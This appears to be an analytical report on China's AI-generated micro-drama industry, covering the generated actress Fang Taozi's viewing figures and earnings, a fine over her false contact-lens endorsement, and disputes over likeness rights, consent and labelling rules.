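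Viewing figures should be better evidence, since they record what people did. 新浪网's *AI短剧产量占比超95%播放量却不到4%，为什么观众还是更爱真人剧？* (2026) reports that AI dramas made up over 95% of releases in the first quarter but under 4% of plays, and that live-action dramas had 25 times as many plays. This is hard to reconcile with the research firm DataEye's count of 130 billion plays of AI dramas in that quarter, cited in World Journal's *AI短劇「極速革命」 改寫影視產業生態*. Twenty-five times as many would be 3.25 trillion, or about 26 plays a day for every person in China. The 4% may be based on a much narrower definition of AI drama.

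Even if the figure were correct, it would reflect promotion and the large stock of older filmed serials as well as viewers' preferences. The opposite evidence has the same weakness. In early April, the AI series 《菩提临世真人AI版》 reached the top of Hongguo's overall popularity chart, ahead of every filmed drama, but its viewers may have wanted that story and not cared whether its performers were generated.

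### Why Fang did better than earlier AI actors

Yaoke Media's two generated actors drew little response in March 2026, and iQIYI's database of artists caused an uproar in April. The uproar was partly about consent, as several artists denied having authorised any AI use of their faces. People can be angry about that without minding a generated face that belongs to nobody, so these reactions don't establish that the public rejected AI actors in the spring and came round to them in the summer.

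Acceptance had been growing before then. Zhang (2026), in *AI-generated 'digital human' dramas gain traction in China*, reported that in January, series with human-looking characters made up 38% of a top-100 ranking of short dramas adapted from comics and novels, up from 7% a year earlier. The strongest public disgust came in late June and July, as Fang was becoming famous.

That timing counts against habituation, the idea that people got used to generated faces. Mo Zheng said AI dramas were popular at the start of the year, but viewers then grew tired of how they looked. DataEye's figures for May fit his account, with plays of new AI dramas on Douyin growing by only 7%, much more slowly than before. Habituation may still have helped a little by making a generated lead less shocking in June than in January.

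Zhang attributes the weakening of the uncanny valley to more realistic faces, and better pictures surely helped Fang. But her makers' work on her features and skin helped her more than a new model did, since the makers of the faces that disgusted people in July had access to video models of the same generation.

The evidence is somewhat better for the story as the explanation. Yaoke's two actors, who lacked a story that viewers recognised from their own lives, attracted almost nobody. Fang's second season kept her face but lost some of the first season's credibility, and it drew complaints. Both comparisons support this explanation, though the cases also differed in other ways.

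A different audience could explain a good deal too. The table combines Minglue's survey with the figure that 邵 gives for *The Laid-off Girl*.

| Audience | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All micro-dramas, February 2026 | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| AI dramas, February 2026 | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| *The Laid-off Girl*, July 2026 | 78% | 22% |

Shao doesn't say where the 78% comes from, and Minglue's AI dramas include cartoons, but the gap is still too wide to ignore. AI dramas had mostly served men who liked fantasy, while women, who made up most of the micro-drama audience, had fewer AI dramas to watch. There were already signs in Minglue's survey that human-looking AI dramas could appeal to women. Their viewers leaned towards stories about school, domineering bosses and tormented romance, all of which were also among women's favourites.

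Many of Fang's fans may therefore never have disliked AI actors. Douyin could test this by checking how people who finished the first season had responded to earlier AI dramas in their feeds. If most had swiped past them, Fang changed their behaviour. But if most had seldom been shown one, she reached people the makers of AI drama had ignored, and her success is little evidence of whether viewers disgusted by AI faces can learn to like them.

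## Whether a generated star makes money

In August 2026, after more than 200 million plays, the first season of *The Laid-off Girl* still hadn't earned back its costs. Chinese platforms pay the makers of AI dramas very little per play.

### What the views brought in

*200部才出1个爆款！超九成AI短剧处于亏损状态* (吕, 2026) puts the makers' share in 2026 at 5 to 10 yuan per 10,000 plays. The series had about 220 million plays on Douyin at the end of July, just before the second season began. At that rate, the first season would have earned 110,000 to 220,000 yuan (about US$16,000 to US$32,000) by then. The 250 million plays reported in English headlines would bring 125,000 to 250,000 yuan.

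Feifeifei told 陈 that the season took less than a month to make. Based on her figure, computing cost roughly 110,000 to 190,000 yuan. She didn't mention wages. AI film jobs pay about 8,000 to 20,000 yuan a month, so three people would cost 24,000 to 60,000 yuan for a month.

| First season | Yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 220 million plays | 110,000 to 220,000 | Borrowed: industry rate |
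| Computing | 110,000 to 190,000 | Feifeifei's own figure |
| Wages, three people for a month | 24,000 to 60,000 | Borrowed: typical pay for AI film jobs |
| Result | loss of 140,000 to profit of 86,000 | |

吕 names no source for the rate per play, and Guangzhou Wode, the company behind the series, hasn't published what Douyin paid it. According to 陈橙子, Douyin labelled the series an exclusive, which may earn more than the usual rate. The wage bill depends on whether it includes the time the team spent learning the tools. Three months' pay for three people would be 72,000 to 180,000 yuan, in which case the season's profit could be at most 38,000 yuan.

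Borrowing the production cost as well would give a more favorable result, because a typical episode of the monster thriller *The Inverse Zone* costs 4,000 to 5,000 yuan. Twelve episodes would cost 48,000 to 60,000 yuan, about half of Feifeifei's lowest figure for computing alone. 《归墟》, a 12-episode series that a full-time father, Jiang Lan, made on one computer, is a closer match. DoNews' *1.6 亿播放赚 39 万* puts his computing cost at nearly 200,000 yuan, or about 2,000 yuan a minute. Feifeifei's works out to 1,600 to 2,700 yuan a minute for a 70-minute season.

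DoNews reports that some small teams spend far less by testing movements at low resolution on their own graphics card and enlarging only the clips they keep. This cuts the cost of a usable five-second shot from more than 20 yuan to less than 1 yuan. But the card costs over 15,000 yuan, and somebody has to keep the software running.

### Four different rates

Other reports give much higher rates. Huxiu's *AI短剧的真相* (2026) takes its figures from Securities Times, which counts income per thousand plays. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI短劇半年上線逾22萬部 1000部AI漫劇僅1部爆款* (2026) takes its rates from Wen Nan, who has long worked in film and television. The table converts all the rates to yuan per 10,000 plays.

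| Reported by | Before the fall | 2026 | 220 million plays at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 吕 | 30 to 100 | 5 to 10 | 110,000 to 220,000 |
| 聯合新聞網 | 800 to 1,000 | 100 | 2.2 million |
| Huxiu | 600 | 150 to 300 | 3.3 to 6.6 million |

Even at a rate of 100 yuan, the season would have earned about ten times its likely costs, and Feifeifei could hardly have lost money. The lowest rate therefore fits her case best. The higher rates may be based only on plays that carried an advertisement, or on all advertising income before the platform takes its share.

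DoNews describes a creator who received 390,000 yuan for 160 million plays, or about 24 yuan per 10,000, under an earlier scheme that paid only for valid plays. On those terms, Fang's first season would have earned about 536,000 yuan and made a clear profit. Late payment might also explain the August shortfall. In *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Yang Yang, who runs a platform for people in the short-drama business, says it takes about two months to judge a drama's income. Fang's series was only two months old in mid-August.

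### Why each play earns less

The rate fell steeply according to all the reports, and supply is the simplest explanation. If advertisers and subscribers spend twice as much on AI dramas as the year before, but viewers play ten times as many episodes, each play earns a fifth of what it did.

Something similar has happened to Chinese short dramas abroad. According to DataEye figures in World Journal's *錢被誰掙了？*, companies there ran more than four times as many different advertisements for their dramas in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Viewers' payments in the apps grew by only 13%, so income per advertisement fell by almost three-quarters.

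Copying divides the audience further. The producer Feng Jun told Lv and colleagues that a rival needs at least half a month to copy a filmed drama but only a day or two to copy a generated one. According to Huxiu, the producer Ren Yiduo said that one platform had itself given the same script to seven AI companies, which changed little more than the faces and backgrounds.

Wen Nan says that many platforms have also dropped their guaranteed payments and cut the makers' share of income. A platform employee told Huxiu that the flood of poor AI dramas had multiplied the cost of reviewing them and that few viewers finished them. Makers can't check how much of the fall in their income comes from weaker advertising and how much from a smaller share, because the platforms don't show them the original records.

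Generation has become more expensive. 吕 reports that the cost of a minute of animated AI comic rose from 100 yuan to between 200 and 300. Shi Yiyuan, who makes short dramas in Zhengzhou, accepted an order for 180 minutes at 400 yuan a minute, a total of 72,000 yuan. Computing for the first six episodes cost him nearly 800 yuan a minute. DoNews reports that computing for the whole job cost more than 60,000 yuan, before he had paid for voices.

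### Do nine in ten lose money?

According to the headline of 吕's article, more than 90% of AI dramas lose money. The article applies a similar figure, about 90%, to companies, and gives no source. The difference matters because one hit can pay for a company's losses on many failures. The AI fantasy 《万妖图录传》, which began with a team of six, may have earned nearly 20 million yuan over 11 seasons that cost about 100,000 yuan each. That is one insider's estimate, and neither the makers nor the platform has confirmed it. If it is right, the profit would cover the losses on almost 190 dramas that each cost 100,000 yuan and earned nothing.

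The 90% figure is probably too low for dramas that earn money only from views. 吕 puts the break-even point at 50 million plays, which fewer than 1.3% of AI dramas reach. That many plays earn 25,000 to 50,000 yuan, enough to cover 100 minutes of cheap AI comic. A better-looking drama of the same length costs about 100,000 yuan, so it needs 100 to 200 million plays, and only about one AI drama in 210 passes 100 million. Companies that generate dramas to order for a fixed fee don't depend on views in this way, but they can still lose money, as happened with Shi's order.

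The number of such companies at work fell from 1,216 to 698 in the first quarter of 2026. This is better evidence of trouble than the 90% figure because it is an actual count, but a company can also stop taking orders because it has found more profitable work.

Higher percentages also circulate, but they refer to other things. The "95%" in World Journal is the opinion of one man, Li Tao, about people who make dramas for foreign markets. He had invested 600,000 yuan and got back 200,000 to 300,000. The "99 percent" in Lv and colleagues is what insiders expect for companies that enter the business without experience.

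Huxiu, citing DataEye, reports that the top 5% of projects collect 70% of the profits, and warns that some of its figures are companies' own estimates. It adds that only 3 to 5% of mid-tier companies make money, and at most 2% of those below them. If every project in the top 5% and 5% of the rest made a profit, just under 10% of all projects would be profitable, which is close to the usual claim. This is weak support for that claim, because the figures mix projects with companies and may all come from the same firm. The 70% is probably a share of the combined profits of the projects that made money. It can't be a share of the industry's net profit in any ordinary sense, because most of the other projects lose money and those losses would have to be subtracted.

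Even large micro-drama companies have low profit margins. Dianzhong Tech, one of the biggest, earned a profit of about 145 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 14.5 billion yuan, or 1%.

### The same sum for a filmed drama

DataEye estimates that a good live-action micro-drama with paid episodes costs about 1.5 million yuan to make, while an AI one with human-looking characters can cost less than 200,000. Chen Qi, a film producer quoted by 聯合新聞網, estimates a smaller saving of about two-thirds for AI comics.

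But companies often spend more on paying platforms to promote a drama than on making it. Huxiu puts promotion at about 70% of the total cost. A filmed drama might therefore cost 1.5 million yuan to make and 3.5 million to promote. If the company generates it for 200,000 and spends the same amount on promotion, the total falls from 5 million to 3.7 million, a saving of 26%. Wang Ke, a co-founder of the AI company HiDream.ai, told 吕 that AI has made dramas cheap to produce but hasn't solved the high cost of getting them seen.

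Experienced promotion teams get back 1.03 to 1.07 yuan for every yuan they spend. If that return excludes production costs, spending 3.5 million yuan on promotion brings in 105,000 to 245,000 yuan more than was spent. That surplus could be just enough to pay for the generated drama, but not for the filmed one.

Producers who film need other income, and some of it can come from Hongguo, which offers a higher guarantee for live action. That guarantee can make a cheaply shot drama profitable before anyone watches it. Viewers are also more willing to pay for episodes of live-action dramas, according to GF Securities research cited by Huxiu. Huxiu expects human actors to keep an advantage with advertisers too, because a brand wants viewers to trust the person holding its product.

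Fang's makers probably spent less than usual on promotion, since the series came out with almost no advance publicity. They hoped to earn money from advertisers.

### What Fang could charge

By early August, Fang had a price list on Juliang Xingtu, a marketplace where advertisers book Douyin creators. 鍾 gives the prices as 168,000 yuan for a video of up to 20 seconds, 208,000 for 21 to 60 seconds and 258,000 for anything longer. Headlines that put a 60-second advertisement at about 250,000 yuan were wrong, because a video of that length falls in the 208,000-yuan band. At 10 yuan per 10,000 plays, 250 million plays would earn 250,000 yuan, slightly less than the top price for a single video.

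These are asking prices, set by the makers or the platform's pricing system on the assumption that an advertiser might pay more for Fang than for many human influencers with over a million followers. They don't show whether anyone paid that much, how many videos were sold, or what discount a buyer could get.

The contact lens order is the only one with a fee on record, 68,288 yuan, which is 41% of the lowest listed price and 26% of the highest. Those percentages may overstate what she earns relative to the list, because the order covered more than one video. However, the company may have agreed the fee before it posted the list. The advertiser hadn't paid when the regulator ruled because the order was unfinished.

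Makers want advertisers because even the lower fee equals the income from 68 to 137 million plays, and the company doesn't have to share it with an actress. Three orders at that fee would have paid for all the computing in the first season.

Fang may have had other advertising income. 陈橙子 noticed what looked like ads for milk tea and sunscreen spray in the characters' everyday videos, but nobody has reported a payment. Other AI series have also sold products. *NOVA*, about a girl group, featured a beauty brand and took commercial work for its heroine's account, according to 琅琅悅讀. NOWnews' *AI人代言隱眼惹議！* reports that viewers of the AI comic 《予你深情侵入餘生》 bought more than 2,000 copies of a bracelet that the hero gives the heroine. A bracelet is easier for a fictional character to sell than a contact lens, because buyers can see what they are getting and don't need the character to tell them how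 it feels.

### The contact lens case

Anhui Huaxin Enterprise Management was advertising a coloured lens sold as NUTNUTLOOK. Guangzhou Wode made the videos and posted them on Fang's Douyin account. The videos continued the story of the series. In them, Fang's character said she had worn her lenses all day and found them comfortable, and asked whether viewers wanted to try them. She also said a design feature let her blink without worrying.

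Commenters immediately pointed out that she had no eyes. The videos disappeared within days, and the market regulator in Guangzhou's Panyu District opened its investigation on 11 August. Its findings cover videos from 3 to 5 August. City News Service notes that earlier reports described an advertisement for the same brand on 31 July, which was either a separate video or the same campaign reported under another date.

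The regulator issued decision number 788 on 13 November. 徐 (2026), in *AI虚拟人“方桃子”称美瞳“戴一天很舒服”，运营方被罚68288元*, gives its two findings:

- The company had invented the effects of using the product, which made the advertisement false.
- Contact lenses are Class III medical devices, the category with the highest risk, and the company had advertised them without the certificate that medical advertising needs.

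When one act breaks several rules, Chinese law applies the rule with the heaviest fine. The regulator used Article 55(3) of the Advertising Law, which covers companies that make or publish an advertisement they know, or should know, to be false. It told Guangzhou Wode to stop and fined it 68,288 yuan, equal to the fee for the advertising order.

That fine was lenient. Article 55(3) sets the fine at three to five times the fee, which would have been 204,864 to 341,440 yuan. It also has the regulator confiscate the fee, but here there was nothing to confiscate. 徐 gives no reason for the low fine. It may be that the company had taken the videos down before the investigation began, since China's Administrative Penalty Law allows a fine below the minimum when the offender has reduced the harm.

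World Journal reported that the person in charge at the company admitted the team had been careless about the legal review. The company ended up 136,576 yuan worse off than if it had finished the order and collected the fee, a difference about equal to the computing cost of the whole first season. It also gave up any further fees when it suspended advertising work.

### Why Fang can't recommend a lens

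A testimonial is useful because the speaker has tried the product and the buyer hasn't. A human actress may lie about it, but she could also wear the lenses for a day and tell the truth. Fang's claim was false even if every customer found the lenses comfortable, because she hadn't worn them.

Her picture is also poor evidence of how a lens looks when worn. A photograph of a human model shows roughly how it looks on one eye, while a video model draws whatever the prompt and reference pictures lead it to draw. One commenter said the company could get any effect it wanted with a single instruction.

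The company could have argued that the advertisement was fiction, since viewers know Fang is a character, the advertisement was written as part of her story, and nobody thinks a cartoon tiger has tasted the cereal it advertises. But cartoon mascots don't usually describe how a medical device felt after a day's use. Fang's makers also run her account as if she were alive and built her appeal on seeming real. The joke about her missing eyes shows that many viewers knew she wasn't real, but some could still have taken her words as a summary of what real wearers feel.

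Lawyers disagree about whether the rules on endorsers apply to an AI figure. Article 16 forbids advertisers of medical devices to use an endorser, and Zhao Liangshan told NOWnews that the lens videos broke this ban. Shen Yaling, a Beijing lawyer quoted by World Journal, thinks the rules don't apply to an AI figure because she has no legal personality. The law's definition of an endorser, a person or organisation that recommends something in its own name or image, supports Shen's view. The regulator didn't have to settle the point, because the invented experience and the missing certificate were enough.

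Both lawyers agree the companies are responsible for what Fang says. If a bad lens injured someone, Zhao says, the brand would be liable first and Guangzhou Wode could be liable with it. Douyin might have to identify the seller. Guidelines in Hainan and Ningbo let advertisers use AI figures as visual material if they label the advertisement clearly, but forbid invented experiences. Fang could therefore still hold a cup of milk tea in a video with a caption listing its ingredients, but she couldn't say she liked the taste.

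### What became of the scandal-free star

In July an industry insider told 星島頭條 that AI actors carry no risk of scandal, and HK01 gave that as the reason for brands' interest in Fang. Her first reported advertisement caused a public row within about a week.

The insider was right about private life, since Fang can't drink and drive or evade taxes, and a brand that has lost money on a disgraced star will value that. But endorsers also get into trouble for what they say in advertisements, and a generated performer says whatever her company writes. She may be riskier here than a human, who can refuse a script or at least ask to try the product first.

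The law also makes human endorsers bear some of the cost. In 2022 a Guangzhou regulator punished the actress Jing Tian for saying that an ordinary food could block the absorption of fat and sugar. According to 联合早报's *中国演员景甜广告代言违法 被处罚700多万人民币*, it confiscated the 2.579 million yuan she had earned, fined her another 4.642 million, and dealt with the food company separately. Fang has no money or legal existence, so her owner would have no endorser to share a penalty with.

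The owner cannot blame the technology either. On 1 August the sanitary products brand babysheep posted an AI-made advertisement in which a woman complains that she can smell a companion's period. A customer service worker told angry customers that AI had made the video, which made people angrier. In November a regulator in Quanzhou fined the company 450,000 yuan, as 世界新聞網's *安睡褲廣告調侃「月經氣味」被罰45萬元 網：大快人心* reports.

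A company whose human star misbehaves can end her contract and promote someone else. Guangzhou Wode can't distance itself from Fang that way, because its staff wrote the line about the lenses and she is the lead of its most successful series.

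## Whose face a generated performer has, and what Chinese law requires

When viewers said Fang looked too much like the actress Nana Komatsu, Feifeifei denied it and said the company had registered the copyright in its characters.

The copyright registration doesn't resolve the complaint, because copyright protects whoever made a picture, while the likeness right protects the person it shows. A photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait but, under Article 1019 of China's Civil Code, can't publish it without the sitter's consent. If Fang's face were Komatsu's, Guangzhou Wode would likewise need Komatsu's consent to publish it. Copyright registration is voluntary in China, and the office that handles it doesn't compare a character's face with those of living people.

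In March 2026, a model named Ma and a photographer complained about an AI fantasy drama with over 23 million views. The platform took the drama down, and the settlement covered both likeness and copyright, according to *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026).

The registration might still help the company against anyone who copies Fang. In August 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced a ruling that digital avatars are works of art protected by copyright (China IP Law Update, *Digital Avatars are Works of Art and Protected by Copyright*). The same court has treated a picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion as the work of the user who wrote the prompts and chose the result (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*). But the Supreme People's Court avoided the question when it issued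 its first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026. Li Jian, who heads its intellectual property division, said opinions had differed too widely, China Youth Daily reported.

### Who has to recognise the face

The Civil Code defines a likeness as the outward appearance by which people can recognise a particular person, as shown in a film, sculpture, painting or other medium. The definition sets no minimum degree of similarity and doesn't require a face. People's Daily's *“AI换脸”侵害肖像权吗？* (2023) describes a case in which an app let paying users replace the face of an influencer, Lin, in her own video. Lin won because people could still recognise her from the costume, gestures and setting.

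The Supreme People's Court's September guidance, titled Opinions, applies the same test to AI. Under Article 4, a company infringes a person's rights if it uses AI to process their name or likeness, produces a virtual figure that people can identify as them, and uses or publishes the figure without consent. A similar rule covers cloned voices.

The Civil Code doesn't specify who must recognise the person in an image. Ruan (2026) proposes three standards in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, depending on the type of harm. If the harm is to the person's dignity, it is enough that she recognises herself. If it is to her identity, people who know her must be confident that the image can only be her. If it is to commercial value, the general public must recognise her at once, without seeing her photograph beside the image. This is a law professor's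 proposal, but it helps explain why a star and an unknown model may need different evidence.

A copied face is the easy case. If a studio gives a video model an actress's photograph as a reference and the generated performer has her face, viewers will identify her even if the studio changes her hair.

Fan Baile, an entertainment lawyer in Beijing, told the L.A. Times that AI can keep 70 to 80% of a person's likeness while altering minor features, which makes the resemblance harder to assess. But a percentage means little unless we know which features remain. A studio could keep 80% of a woman's face and still make her hard to recognise by removing an unusual mole and a crooked smile, or it could change much more and leave her recognisable by the mole.

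Yang Jinwei of the AI company RealAI says some producers keep a generated face similar enough to a public figure's for viewers to recognise, but change details so that a platform's software won't match it with the original photographs. According to Global Times' *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns*, they do this by using an encoder to turn each source face into a long list of numbers that represent its contours, proportions, skin and habitual expressions. They then take a weighted average of several lists, and an image model draws a new face from the result.

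If one actress has a weight of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the new face will probably still look like the first actress, and she may have a likeness claim. If 20 faces have a weight of 0.05 each, the new face will probably look like none of them, so nobody has a claim.

The 20 actresses might instead complain about the use of their data. Under Article 6 of the Opinions, training a model on lawfully public personal information doesn't usually infringe anyone's rights if the use is reasonable and the person hasn't expressly refused. Uses with a major effect on someone require consent. An actress would first have to discover that her photographs were used in the blend, then show that supplying one-twentieth of the generated face had a major effect on her. A court might also decide that blending photographs isn't training, in which case Article 6 wouldn't apply.

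Komatsu's claim to Fang's face looks weak. Viewers saying that Fang looks like Komatsu is weaker evidence than viewers identifying her as Komatsu, and it is harder to argue that the face identifies one person when some viewers named other actresses. But the comparison with Komatsu was common enough to reach headlines, so a court might want better evidence. Researchers could show stills of Fang to people who know Komatsu's films and ask them to name the actress, if they recognise one. Asking whether Fang looks like Komatsu would suggest the answer. They should also include photographs of human models with similar features, to see how often people name Komatsu by mistake.

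Komatsu might not be able to rely on the Civil Code. When someone infringes a likeness online, China's rules for cross-border cases apply the law of the place where the injured person usually lives, so a Chinese court might have to decide her claim under Japanese law.

### The "pretty journalist" ruling

On 23 March 2026, the Beijing Internet Court published details of a case brought by an actress who had found her face on a character in a 44-episode drama. Commenters thought she had acted in it. She sued the production company and the company that streamed the series (Cao, 2026, *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute*). The producer called the resemblance a coincidence.

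The court didn't name her, but Phụ nữ và Gia đình's *Sau Dương Tử, Địch Lệ Nhiệt Ba thắng kiện* identifies her as Dilraba Dilmurat. *AI漫劇最常偷的5張女神臉* (張, 2026) reports that Dilraba's studio announced on 23 April that she had won a case against two companies, Hangzhou Qianyan and Fuyang Zhishang, with the same remedies. This is probably the same case as the March ruling.

The producer said it had used only prompts such as "pretty journalist" and that a resemblance to somebody was statistically probable. Some AI dramas could contain accidental resemblances, since video models can drift towards real actors' faces even when nobody asks for them. But when the court asked the company to show how it had made the character, the company couldn't, citing technical and account problems.

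Judge Zhao Qi held that a generated face can infringe even if it differs slightly from the original, as long as the public recognises the person and she hasn't agreed. The two segments strongly resembled the actress, and public comments had named her. The streaming company had the right to distribute the drama, but Phụ nữ và Gia đình's *Triệu Lệ Dĩnh kiện nền tảng phim ngắn sử dụng AI* reports that the court treated this as legally separate from the right to use someone's face. The court also found that the company had failed to review the content. Both companies had to apologise publicly and compensate her, and neither appealed.

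The case doesn't settle what happens to a producer who can prove that a resemblance was accidental. Li Zhenwu, a Shanghai lawyer, told CNA that a recognisable face may infringe whether the cause is imitation or coincidence. But Article 3 of the Opinions makes liability depend on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. A producer who checked the face carefully and kept good records might escape damages, though it would probably have to stop using the face once it learned of the resemblance.

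Producers have another reason to keep records: according to Mondaq, if a party holds key electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the Opinions let the court assume that the data would hurt that party's case. Feifeifei's team should have plenty of records, including the prompts, the two other faces generated with Fang's and the edits that added her freckles. Saved files would be enough, even though the team might not be able to generate the same face again in court.

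### The model who became a villain

Ordinary people have a harder time. In late March a friend sent a screenshot of *The Peach Blossom Hairpin* (《桃花簪》), a 72-episode AI drama, to a blogger known as Baicai, who posts about traditional Chinese dress. A lecherous minor character had the same face, make-up, clothes and accessories as Baicai in a set of photographs he had posed for at the previous year's Spring Festival. In episode 11, the character's wife, who beat women and abused animals, looked like Qihai, a commercial model.

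Baicai complained to Hongguo, but his first screenshots had no timestamps or links, so lawyers told him they would make poor evidence. World Journal reported that someone quietly replaced the character's face after he went public. On 3 April Hongguo announced that it had removed the series and barred its maker from uploading anything new for 15 days, because the maker hadn't shown that it had followed the rules on faces. *Outcry over AI images in drama series* (Cao, 2026) reports more than 40 million views for the drama, but World Journal gives almost the same number as the drama's popularity score on Hongguo, which isn't a count of plays.

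Producers told World Journal that licensing every face was unrealistic when computing for a drama of this kind could cost as little as 5,000 yuan (about US$740). Some thought the worst that could happen was removal. If a series needed 20 faces at 100 yuan each, licensing them would cost 2,000 yuan. If removal cost the producer only the 5,000 yuan spent on computing, stealing the faces would be cheaper on average unless the chance of removal was above 40%. Damages or a longer ban on uploads would lower that threshold.

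A court heard Qihai's lawsuit over the series in October but hadn't ruled by late November, according to HK01. The platform submitted photographs of similar-looking models and argued that countless people look alike. That is a serious defence if the law requires the face to identify only her. Under Ruan's standards, Qihai would struggle to claim for commercial value, because most viewers had never seen her. Her identity claim is stronger, since a fan recognised her in the drama and told her. She also says the drama damaged her reputation, and the Opinions protect people when a recognisable digital figure behaves badly and lowers their standing.

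On 24 November she complained about a second AI drama, *Ugly Fox* (《醜狐》), in which a villain had her hairline and the mole at the corner of her mouth. She put the overall resemblance at 80% and asked the makers to pay her acting fee. Her lawyer, Zhao Yijie, says a court can stop one drama but is unlikely to order a company to remove a person's features from an AI model, so other producers can keep generating the same face. A single lawsuit can take a year.

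Suing the platform may be more effective than suing producers one by one. The actress Zhao Liying has sued Hongguo's operator, its parent company in the Douyin group and an individual over characters and cover images that she says used her face. The court heard the case on 10 November and hasn't yet ruled. Some reports put her claim at 810,000 yuan, but World Journal says the figure may come from another case. If the court follows the March ruling, Hongguo can't defend itself simply by arguing that others made the dramas. Judge Zhao Qi has also said that a large volume of uploads is no excuse.

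### Consent and what it covers

On 2 April, the Actors Committee of the China Federation of Radio and Television Associations, an industry body, condemned the use of actors' images and voices to train AI without permission. It also said that labelling content as AI-generated doesn't remove liability if people can link the content to a particular actor (City News Service, *Actors Body Hits Out At Rampant AI Cloning of Voice, Image*, 2026). The committee can't make law, and the Supreme People's Court later took a more permissive view of training on public information. But the committee is right about labels, because telling viewers that a picture is AI-generated doesn't mean the person in it agreed to it.

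Even an announcement of consent can leave unclear what the actors agreed to. World Journal reported that actors including Yu Hewei and Zhang Ruoyun denied signing an AI authorisation after iQIYI said that artists had joined its performer library. Both sides could be telling the truth if "joining" meant only that the actors were willing to consider offers. An actor might let a company list his name without letting it scan his face, or allow a scan without agreeing to any particular film.

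Joey Wong, who is 59 and retired from acting in 2004, gave much clearer consent. NetEase used her younger face in an 87-second trailer for its *Tianxia* online games, according to China Daily's *AI doubles of veteran stars spark debate* (2026). World Journal reports that the game will also include a character modelled on her. Her consent covers only her own likeness, so if the trailer copied a protected shot or costume from *A Chinese Ghost Story*, NetEase might also need permission from the film's owners.

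Other actors have limited what can be made with their likeness. The Hong Kong actor Lawrence Ng, 62, licensed his face as it looked at 20 for one film. Qi Wei kept the right to review and veto the script and finished episodes of her AI drama. Viewers still objected to an upskirt shot in the first drama made with her double, according to a report linked in HK01's *趙麗穎遭「AI盜臉」怒告3方*. A veto helps only if the actor uses it, and checking hundreds of generated shots takes time.

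Extras are rarely in a position to demand a veto. World Journal reports offers of 100 yuan for one drama, 500 for a year and 500 to 1,500 for a permanent licence. A hundred yuan is about a day's pay for an extra in 2026, but it lets the company use the face in every episode. A face-licensing platform in Sichuan arranged more than 100 orders worth nearly 70,000 yuan in its first two months, according to 聯合新聞網. One seller there keeps 70% of the price. If that share is typical, people licensing their faces earned less than 490 yuan per order on average.

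A fair licence would have to settle more than the fee:

| Question | A fair answer |
|---|---|
| Which work? | One named film or series, as in Ng's contract |
| Which uses? | Drama, advertising and livestreams listed separately, with training allowed only if the actor agrees |
| For how long? | A fixed term, with a new fee for any extension |
| What may the character do? | The actor approves the script and finished scenes |
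| Who owns altered versions? | The contract says who controls and earns from a younger, older or restyled face |
| How does it end? | The actor can withdraw for stated reasons, and the company deletes the scans |

Liu Jing, a lawyer in Beijing, told 星島頭條 that licences need clear limits on content, length and use, and that actors should be able to withdraw in certain circumstances. Meng Xiangyu, a lawyer in Sichuan, warns against "permanent" and "irrevocable" clauses and says nobody can sell the rights to their likeness outright.

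Under the Civil Code, courts must already read an ambiguous clause about the use of a likeness in favour of the person whose likeness it is. If the contract sets no clear term, either side can end it at any time with reasonable notice. An actor can also leave a fixed-term contract early for a good reason, but may have to compensate the company. A 1,500-yuan "lifetime buyout" may therefore be less binding than it looks, though an extra might have to go to court to prove it.

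### Labels, permits and removals

China's rules on labelling AI content took effect in September 2025, according to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*. They require a visible notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the service that generated or processed the content. On a generated video, the visible notice must appear on the opening frame and near the player. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check the metadata and add a notice where necessary.

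Draft rules specifically for digital humans would go further. The Cyberspace Administration of China published them in April 2026 and took comments until 6 May, according to am730. They cover figures generated entirely by algorithms as well as those based on real people, according to ECNS's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (2026), so they could apply to Fang. The draft calls for a prominent "digital human" label throughout the display, so the AI label below her captions might not be enough. Anews' *China moves to regulate digital humans amid boom in virtual services* (2026) reports that it would also require consent for any digital human with the identifiable features of a specific person. These duties won't be binding until the regulator issues a final version.

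Micro-dramas also need approval before release. Under the system that the broadcasting regulator introduced in June 2024, the budget largely determines who reviews them:

| Budget in yuan | Main reviewer |
|---|---|
| 1 million or more | National broadcasting regulator |
| 300,000 to 1 million | Provincial regulator |
| Below 300,000 | The platform |

Platforms may not show a drama without the licence or filing number for its tier. A good filmed drama usually belongs in the top tier. AI has lowered budgets so much that a generated drama can fall in the bottom tier, where the reviewer is instead a platform that may profit from it. Zheng Ning, a media law specialist at the Communication University of China, told Cao that review had become simpler for AI dramas and that makers could release dozens of episodes in a day. Zheng wants stricter enforcement of the rules on labelling and on filing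 before release.

On 1 November the broadcasting regulator began a campaign against stolen faces, stolen voices and vulgar content in micro-dramas. Hongguo had already removed 1,718 animated dramas in the first quarter and taken action against 670 over AI-generated material. China Daily's *AI misusers must face harsher music* (2026) reports these as separate figures, while Cao treats the 670 as part of the 1,718.

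Hongguo later announced larger removals, first of 3,522 titles and then of 20,941. HK01 describes the latest batch only as titles that broke the rules, so the number doesn't show how many faces producers stole. On 17 November Hongguo published a separate total of 43,992 suspected likeness cases up to October. That total includes titles Hongguo blocked before release or let producers repair, although HK01's headline says it took them all down. Hongguo's system caught 99% of the cases in advance, leaving about 440 that it missed.

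A free tool that Hongguo launched in August has checked nearly 800,000 pieces of material and rejected more than 90,000, or about one in nine. It could keep an honest producer from unknowingly finishing a series that uses a star's face. But the figures don't show how many of the rejected faces a court would have found recognisable, or how many infringing ones the tool missed.

### Actors whom nobody copied

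None of these rules gives actors a claim for losing a potential role to a generated performer. If Xu Peng's former company switches a script to AI production and gives the lead a face that nobody recognises, it hasn't used his likeness, and labour law offers him little help either.

Labels may bring back some work for actors if enough viewers avoid performers they know are generated. Removing AI dramas reduces the competition, but a producer who can make one in three to five days can soon replace it. Permits can also slow releases, but regulators have no duty to consider how many actors a generated drama might have employed before they approve it.

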